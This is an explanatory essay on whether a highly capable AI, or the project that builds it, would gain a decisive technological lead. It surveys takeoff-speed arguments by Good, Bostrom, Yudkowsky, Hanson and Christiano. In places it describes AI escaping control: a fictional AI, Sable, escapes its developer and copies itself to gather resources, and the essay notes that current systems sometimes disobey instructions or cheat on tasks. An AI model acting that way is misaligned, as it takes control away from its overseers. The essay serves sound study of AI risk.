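# Whether a Highly Capable AI Would Gain a Decisive Technological Lead over Humans

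## What a decisive technological lead is and how leads are measured

A decisive technological lead is an advantage in technology so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from imposing its will on everyone else. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to produce such a lead because AI may come to do the research that improves it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would be better than people at designing machines, that its successors would be better still, and that people would soon fall far behind. According to the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and from 2001 the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that such a process could end in human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the winning position a "decisive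 strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

People who agree that very capable AI is coming still disagree about who will end up ahead, and by how much. Some expect the first AI that can do research as well as people to improve so quickly that it, or the project that built it, soon leaves everyone else far behind. Others expect progress to come in many small steps that competitors copy, buy or rediscover, so capable AI spreads through society and nobody gets far ahead. A third group thinks progress may well be gradual but still end in a decisive lead, because a modest head start becomes a large gap once the whole field is moving fast.

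### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, but writers disagree about how capable it must be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, require it to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. One median-level system would add little to a laboratory full of specialists, whereas a system that met the second definition would surpass any individual who has ever lived, since no person is the best at everything. In practice the distinction will be less sharp, because current models are already superhuman at many tasks and Genewein and colleagues expect the first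 AGI to be so too.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people in almost every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues define it more concretely, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition fixes a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited access to future tools could simply build a superintelligence and have it do the work. Physical law and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit even a system that met this standard.

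Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Usage has since changed. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses "slow takeoff" for one that lasts months to years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may expect it to last very different lengths of time.

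The usual explanation for a quick takeoff is an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

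### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom's term for such a lead is decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". He distinguished having the advantage from being willing to use it. A holder that used it could establish what he called a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

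Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has, so the definition names no level of intelligence or particular invention. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same reasoning to AI by imagining a numbered scale of capability. An AI at level 30 may give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals at level 15, but not over rivals only slightly behind. So nobody can say whether a given AI would be powerful enough to take over without also saying what it would be up against.

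Dominating rivals also requires more than being able to destroy them. A state that could ruin all its rivals but could not survive their retaliation has a deterrent, not a decisive advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more workable test, under which an actor must be able, alone, to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. Unlike Bostrom, who separates ability from will, the essay also requires that the actor plausibly be willing to do so. A strange result is that a pathogen that spared only a chosen few would count as decisive in the hands of a terrorist group but not in those of a democracy, though the technology is identical. Bostrom's approach is therefore more useful for questions about technological leads. RAND researchers use a weaker notion, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that reinforces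 itself until the follower can no longer restore balance.

### Three different gaps

Discussions of an AI "lead" often run together three gaps, and evidence about one may say little about the others.

One kind of lead is the gap between an AI and its own developers, which widens as the AI does work they cannot check. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice problems. This can happen in every laboratory at once, so five companies might have equally capable systems and all be losing control of them.

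Another kind of lead is the gap between the leading project and its rivals, which may be companies or countries. This gap could be wide even if the developers kept full control of their AI. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Finally, either the AI or the project may be ahead of society as a whole, which is much larger than a competing laboratory. A project can beat every other AI developer and remain a small part of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that with a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. His comment accompanies Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence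 7*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter.

Society can also fall behind AI when no single project leads. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

In her notes, Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because they work for different owners with different aims. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology. The opposite case is an AI that acts as one agent and is under no one's control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy,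 but that an AI beyond human control might take the top place in it.

### The chain of claims behind a decisive lead

For AI to give someone a decisive lead in the way proponents of this idea describe, several things have to happen in turn. AI has to become good at AI research, and progress has to accelerate as a result. The leader has to stay ahead while that happens, then turn its machine intelligence into technology that works in the physical world or against real computer networks. That technology has to outweigh whatever everyone else can do, possibly by acting together.

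Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that automated research will make the leader's advantage grow by itself until nobody can catch up. On this view, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, including missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and can neutralise its opponents cheaply and at little risk.

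Each step could fail for a different reason. AI might automate most research tasks but leave a few to people, whose speed would then limit progress. Even if AI automated all research, progress might not accelerate for long, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments take time and scarce computing hardware. A leader whose progress does accelerate might not stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that rivals could steal the leader's model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre it runs in.

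Having intelligence is different from turning it into technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat progress in AI, an explosion of new technology and an explosion of industrial output as distinct developments. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Even a new weapon may not be enough for a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

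If any of these five claims is false, the conclusion is weaker, and modest doubts about each add up quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. Someone who expects extreme acceleration may reasonably assign higher probabilities to the later claims, since a very large gap would make countermeasures less effective. The conclusion could also still be true if one of the claims is false, because a leader might reach the same outcome by another route, such as by controlling most of the world's computing hardware.

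Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a country has a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of the AI systems that provide that advantage, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely.

### Calendar lead and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far ahead a leader is. The calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is at a given moment. The two ordinarily move together, and people use them interchangeably, but when progress accelerates, the capability gap can grow even if the calendar lead stays the same.

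At the normal pace, a project that is six months ahead has a lead worth half a year of progress. If it has spent those six months progressing at ten times the normal pace, the same lead is worth five years of progress. The follower is still six months behind, but it faces technology that would normally be five years away. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t and the follower travels the same path with a delay L, the gap is C(t) − C(t − L), which equals v × L when the pace v is steady over that interval. Chan and colleagues likewise calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, so a follower five weeks late is a year behind by today's measure.

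A technological lead measured in years can be converted into a lead in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, half a year of progress is a factor of about three, and five years is a factor of 100,000. They leave open how much those factors would increase capability. Capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further tenfold increase might bring only the same modest improvement as the one before.

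Bostrom thought that close followers might not matter, because takeoff could be shorter than the leader's head start. Grace's summary puts the gaps between leading projects and their nearest followers, in his historical examples, at a few months to a few years. If takeoff is shorter than that, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Even a follower that has already started may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner making a similar point about a rapid intelligence explosion, in which "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". If takeoff lasts years, several projects are more likely to go through it together.

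A gap that opens this way can also shrink. Suppose the leader's pace returns to normal after its burst. The follower, still six months behind, then goes through the same burst, and six months after the leader slows, the gap is again only six months of normal progress. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have to act before the gap shrank.

Either quantity is harder to measure than to define. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so comparisons between released models can miss the real leader. Test scores also depend on how the test is set up. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well an AI works out unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7 percent in the organisers' standard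 software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A rival model that scored 80 percent would look well ahead or well behind depending on which score it was compared with.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues expect them to automate most AI research work within a few years, though measured productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has recently constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, helped port a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Systems of the same generation sometimes disobey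 instructions or cheat on tasks, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too, but the AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test.

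## The case that the first highly capable AI pulls far ahead

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Alan Turing had already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

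Good's argument does not show that the gains would stay large. A machine that is better than people at designing machines might produce a successor only slightly better than itself, and each later gain might be smaller still. If each gain is half as large as the one before, the total is only twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but if each is at least as large as the one before, the total has no limit.

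Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. When that number was slightly below 1, the reaction levelled off. Fermi had calculated the threshold beforehand, but nobody can yet do that for AI. Yudkowsky also thinks that I. J. Good set the starting point for self-improvement too high. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so an AI might begin improving itself while still a worse designer than a human computer scientist, if it could try far more designs.

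### Bostrom's takeoff equation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, breaks the speed of a takeoff into two parts:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Doubling the effort or halving the difficulty therefore doubles the rate of progress. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative, since its terms have no agreed units. It is still useful because it separates how much effort goes in from how much each unit of effort achieves.

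Bostrom expects the effort going into improving the AI to rise during a takeoff. At first the added effort comes from people, because a project that looks promising attracts money, researchers and hardware. Later the AI does more of the work itself, until it contributes more than its developers and the rest of the world combined, a point Bostrom calls the "crossover". After that, every gain in ability also adds to the effort going into the next one.

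The difficulty of improving an AI is harder to predict. Developers usually make the easiest improvements first, which suggests that progress should slow down, but Bostrom gives several reasons why it might not slow near human level. One, from Yudkowsky, is that the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein looks large to people but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI could cross it quickly. Another is that a system might contain both specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner. Improvements to the general reasoner would have no visible effect while it was weaker than the specialised parts, but once it overtook them, the whole system would suddenly start to improve.

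Bostrom gives an example in which people's constant effort doubles an AI's capability every 18 months until the crossover. He assumes that the AI gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and by the same formula the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Within 18 months the AI is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate feedback under favourable assumptions, not to make a forecast. If the difficulty stays constant instead, growth after the crossover is only exponential. Later growth models treat these possibilities more carefully. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth toward a vertical asymptote requires the time taken by each round of improvement to shrink toward zero.

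Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one. He noted that the first human-level system might need a supercomputer that would be expensive to duplicate.

### Comparing takeoff with the follower's lag

Whether rapid progress gives one project a decisive lead depends, for Bostrom, on how the length of the takeoff compares with the follower's lag.

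Suppose that the follower is six months behind and takeoff lasts two months. The leader reaches superintelligence four months before the follower's takeoff begins, when the follower's best AI is still below human level. Now suppose that takeoff lasts five years. When the leader finishes, the follower is four and a half years into its own takeoff. It may still be well behind, particularly if progress was fastest at the end, but it has had AI beyond human level for years and is much better placed to defend itself.

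Bostrom's example lies between these two. Takeoff lasts a year and the follower is six months behind, so their takeoffs overlap. The leader needs nine months to reach the crossover and only three more to reach superintelligence. When it gets there, the follower is at month six, three months short of its own crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive advantage and could use it to disable its rival.

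A shorter lag changes the result. A follower only six weeks behind is at month ten and a half when the leader finishes. It has passed the crossover, is improving quickly, and will reach superintelligence six weeks later. The lag should therefore be compared with the final, steepest part of the takeoff, which may be much shorter than the whole.

In these examples, the lag is fixed, but followers can catch up by copying. Yudkowsky notes that countries with more advanced technology do not keep pulling ahead of the rest, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia partly because it could import what others had already worked out. Early humans did keep pulling ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether AI projects resemble countries or species depends on how easily one project can use another's improvements.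 Yudkowsky expected them to be more like species, though mainly because he thought self-improvement would outpace any copying.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for such fast improvement comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but their overall anatomy is much the same. Human brains had little time to evolve a new design, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, and a gene that raises fitness by 3 percent takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have not developed even simple writing. Modest changes to the brain seem to have produced very large gains in power.

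The fossil record also gives little sign that intelligence became harder to improve. If each step had been ten times as difficult as the one before, *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer to evolve from *Homo erectus* than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky finds a further clue in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra intelligence had stopped being worth the energy it used, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, freeing energy for other organs, but our ancestors' brains grew.

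An AI could use each gain in intelligence to make the next improvement. *Homo erectus* could not use its intelligence to redesign its genes, so evolution did not get better at improving intelligence as intelligence grew. Yudkowsky reasons that if a fairly steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a pressure that grew with the gains would produce much faster ones. He expects an AI either to get stuck for lack of ability or to advance quickly, with few systems progressing slowly in between.

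One difficulty is that human power comes partly from language and writing, which let people build on what others have learned. If that was a threshold that a species crosses only once, smarter machines might gain much less than humans did. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility but replies that people may have only just crossed the threshold, since speech transfers a small part of what someone knows, whereas machines might transfer complete skills.

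Paul Christiano, whose *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defends gradual progress, objects that evolution was not selecting for technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides his objection into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to build culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, continually select for whatever makes their systems more useful. On this account, chimpanzees are poor engineers because their survival never depended on engineering. Developers who wanted a useful chimpanzee would have found many intermediate versions before they reached a human, and put each to work.

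Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 debate with Christiano that the human case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear reactors. He concluded that at least one small change to an ape's mind unlocks many abilities at once. Developers who want useful AI might find a similar change, and having most of the ingredients beforehand would not guarantee them most of the benefits.

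The case depends heavily on whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, a question that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises. If so, evolution missed easy gains because it was selecting for other things, and AI developers would probably find those gains early. If not, the ability may require several components that do little until they are all present, and even developers who searched hard for it could see a sudden jump in capability.

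Quintin Pope goes further in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but their genes do not store it, so most of it disappeared with each generation until humans could pass it on through culture. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, because it stores what a model learns in the model itself, which developers can copy.

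Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change in design can make a mind far more powerful. It is weaker evidence that developers will find such a change suddenly, and it is a single case. AI coding has so far developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a succession of better models has followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, whose firmest predictions concern AI that needs little human help to improve. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

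### The version in Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to modern AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emphasise that developers train today's systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and do not understand much of what results. Developers may therefore be unable to predict which model will have a dangerous new ability.

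*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies less than Yudkowsky's earlier work on a particular speed of self-improvement. It argues that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, much as a person can be confident of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. The book's fictional AI, Sable, escapes from its developer and gathers resources by running many copies of itself before it becomes vastly more intelligent. This version of the case is less vulnerable to arguments that self-improvement will be slow. But it mainly supports the claim that AI could get far ahead of humanity, and gives less reason to expect one AI company to get far ahead of another.

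### A missing insight

Bostrom thought that a sudden lead would be more likely if a single missing idea were all that held back human-level AI. Everything else would already be in place, so once a project had the idea, its AI might jump from below human level to far above it while the project's rivals still lacked the idea.

AI since 2020 has mostly not developed like this. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, used much the same design as its predecessor but had more than 100 times as many parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. That design was a version of the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Later progress came from more computing power, better data and a long series of technical improvements.

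The closest thing to a missing insight was probably training models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and it was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. But it did not overtake people in general ability, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method. Another insight could still have a larger effect. Experience since 2020 is mainly evidence against the idea that AI would remain unimpressive until someone found such an insight.

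### Spare hardware

An insight would matter more if plenty of hardware were already available to run the resulting software. Bostrom uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough computing power exists to run vast numbers of copies at great speed when someone first writes human-level software. The longer the software takes, the larger the surplus may become. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, then after a 15-year delay in finding the crucial idea, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computation.

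How far the first system jumps ahead depends on how much hardware it needs. Bostrom calculated that a project whose AI ran on one personal computer could expand it thousands of times over for a million dollars. A project that already needed a supercomputer could not expand so cheaply. Yudkowsky adds that extra hardware might do more than multiply the number of copies. Better algorithms help more on a larger computer, so self-improvement that had been dying out might become self-sustaining when someone ran the system on 100,000 times as much hardware.

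Since 2020, developers have bought larger computing clusters and trained larger models on them as soon as they could, so hardware improvements have fed into AI year by year instead of building up as an unused surplus. Developers already use chips customised for AI, which Bostrom had counted as a possible one-off gain of 10 to 100 times. The leading projects would find it very hard to obtain 1,000 times more computing power at short notice.

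Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained a model could then run many copies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, and generating text takes about two. The computation that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 45 trillion. A copy that works around the clock at 10 tokens a second, perhaps three times the speed of speech, produces about 315 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens is enough for roughly 140,000 copies to work for a year. If the training took three months, the same cluster could run more than half a million copies at once.

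Real clusters would run fewer, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, and long documents require more computation. Developers also need hardware for customers and experiments. Still, a company that trained the first AI able to replace a researcher could immediately run a great many copies of it. Its rivals would have similar clusters, so this would help the leader only until they had a comparable model.

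Bostrom also imagined an AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but so quickly that it mastered the Library of Congress within weeks and became superintelligent as a result. Language models, by contrast, had already read much of the internet before they came anywhere near human ability, so they have already made most of this gain.

### Copying and speed of thought

Each human scientist takes decades to train, but developers can copy a trained AI as many times as their hardware allows. Bostrom adds that copies with a common goal would avoid much of the conflict and poor coordination of human organisations, and might regularly pool what they had learned.

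A large group does not always outperform one person. Garry Kasparov won a chess match against a team of players from around the world who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their abilities badly and that machines might do better, though some problems may be hard to divide.

Modern AI closely fits the first part of this picture. Companies serve millions of people with copies of the same model, and can assign many copies to one project. But the copies are worse at pooling experience than Bostrom imagined, because they mostly exchange written notes, and lasting improvements to the underlying model usually wait until developers train it again. Copying can also help a competitor that is behind, because if it steals a model's parameters, it can run the model without repeating the research that produced it.

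Machines may also think faster. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of operations a second. Faster thinking would help a leader most with long chains of reasoning, which extra workers cannot speed up. But Yudkowsky does not consider speed the most important advantage, and remarks that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

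Current models read, write and program much faster than people, and the two-week port of a 500,000-line program shows how much time this can save. They use some of that speed to reason at length, which improves their answers. But AI research also involves training runs that may last weeks or months, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the results.

### Secrecy

Secrecy helps a leader because rivals cannot copy what they do not know about. Bostrom thought only a small group might know about a takeoff lasting months, but news of one lasting decades would certainly get out. He also thought a project run by an AI might keep secrets better than one run by people, since it would have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

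Leading AI companies have become more secretive since 2020. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing power used to train it. But these companies still employ thousands of people who can change jobs, and they need to sell their models to pay for the next ones. Competitors can learn from a released model that a capability is possible, and Bostrom recognised that knowing this can be enough to make them develop it independently.

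Yudkowsky's 2013 case for a local takeoff also depended partly on technical differences between projects. AI systems were then so diverse that an improvement to one was often useless to another, which would have protected a leader's advantage even without secrecy. He conceded that the economist Robin Hanson had a reasonable argument for expecting the systems to become more alike, and they have. Most leading language models are now variants of the transformer, and a technique that improves one will often improve the others.

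## The case that progress stays spread across many developers

Robin Hanson expects machines to speed up the world economy enormously, but he doubts that one project could race ahead of everyone else as it grows. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008 and later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden growth through self-improvement.

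### Many small improvements

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps its best improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers would become years before almost anyone else. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The team had apparently not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well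 as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

He thought minds were similar. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular ones). A project with a series of deep insights could get far ahead of the others if AI improves mainly through better architecture. But if AI improves mainly through more and better content, developers who share standards and borrow from one another will beat one who works alone and starts from scratch.

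Hanson also doubted that insights could make an AI powerful enough to rule the world. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), or six orders of magnitude, but he guessed that an AI that started out unimportant would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong calculation. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then to need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to develop nanotechnology, with more growth after that. On his figures, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to take an AI from the critical point to nanotechnology.

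Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more closely about what makes one competitor much better than the next. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap, including unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products narrow it. Early life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, whereas the winners in farming and industry gained a much smaller lead, mainly, Hanson thought, because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He thought this did much to explain why human brains took over the world but Douglas Engelbart, with his computer tools, did not.

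Hanson made a related argument about companies in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised. An innovation can bring a firm dramatic gains in its own industry, but it rarely applies far beyond it, so no firm outgrows the economy as a whole. A project that hides its improvements is also at a disadvantage because it has less to sell, while everyone else keeps trading ideas.

In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson restated his case by listing three things that are rare: very sudden technical advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If these were independent, all three would almost never occur together. But a reader replied that the first two are probably linked, because an AI that could improve itself would advance both suddenly and broadly.

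Even if Hanson is right that innovation comes from many small improvements, a single developer might find thousands of them without outside help. Engelbart had a small team, but a developer with enough hardware to run half a million copies of a capable AI researcher would have one of the largest research workforces in the world. It would still lack the large community of users that Hanson's argument also relies on, so the outcome depends heavily on how many of those improvements a laboratory can find by itself.

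Yudkowsky also replied that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky responded that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. He also argued that it is much easier to make the case that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating humans. This claim is much more contestable than his account of innovation. Someone who accepts only his account of innovation has a reason to expect many powerful AIs, but little reason to expect that people will keep up with them.

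### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument for gradual progress rests on fewer assumptions about how innovation works. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasons that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. Weaker systems will therefore have transformed the world before the incredibly intelligent AI arrives. He thinks history mostly supports this pattern. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception, because having slightly too little fissile material makes a bomb far less destructive.

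Christiano made the prediction testable by stating it in terms of world output. In a slow takeoff, output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At roughly the recent rate of 3 percent, doubling takes 23 years.

Suppose output grows by 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.50, or about 2.08, so the takeoff counts as slow. If output instead grows by 3 percent in each of those four years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff counts as fast.

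Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for earlier periods in which output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He considered the 300 years after 1300, because output had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. This case does not technically count, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300.

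The test helps show whether others could resist a leader, because one laboratory could hardly double world output by itself. Farms, factories, banks and governments would have to use its AI, or AI like it. Many organisations would have spent years using systems powerful enough to double output in four years before anyone had a system that could double it in one. They could use those systems to fix security flaws, design weapons and do their own AI research. The project that made the next advance would face opponents with nearly equal AI, and would have much less chance of overpowering them than of overpowering the world of 2018.

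Gradual progress does not guarantee that many developers stay near the frontier. The slightly worse system that precedes each advance might be the same developer's previous model, and Christiano allows that a slow takeoff could be concentrated in one large firm. Competitors would be nearly equal only if they had built similar systems or could rent the leader's. If the leader sold only its second-best model, they would be one step behind, and how much that mattered would depend on the gap between the two models.

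A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's definition and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI output rises from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, which, with a little ordinary growth, doubles the total. The next tripling doubles the total again in just one year, from about twice human output to four times. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first, but two years before AI matched human output, it was producing only a ninth as much.

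The researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff is gradual in the same sense. He estimates that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

When progress is that fast, a lead of a few months can mean a large gap in capability, so a rival that far behind may not have the slightly less capable system that Christiano's argument assumes. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that an initial lead of four months to three years could be enough for a decisive advantage if the leader kept it for a few years.

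### From capability to use

A developer with a much better model than its rivals may not gain much power until people put that model to use. This idea is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades, though they do not predict that its capabilities will stop improving.

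The argument divides progress into four stages, each with its own speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Some lessons come only from real use |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | A capable model may not be a reliable product |
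| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | People need time to learn and to build trust |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

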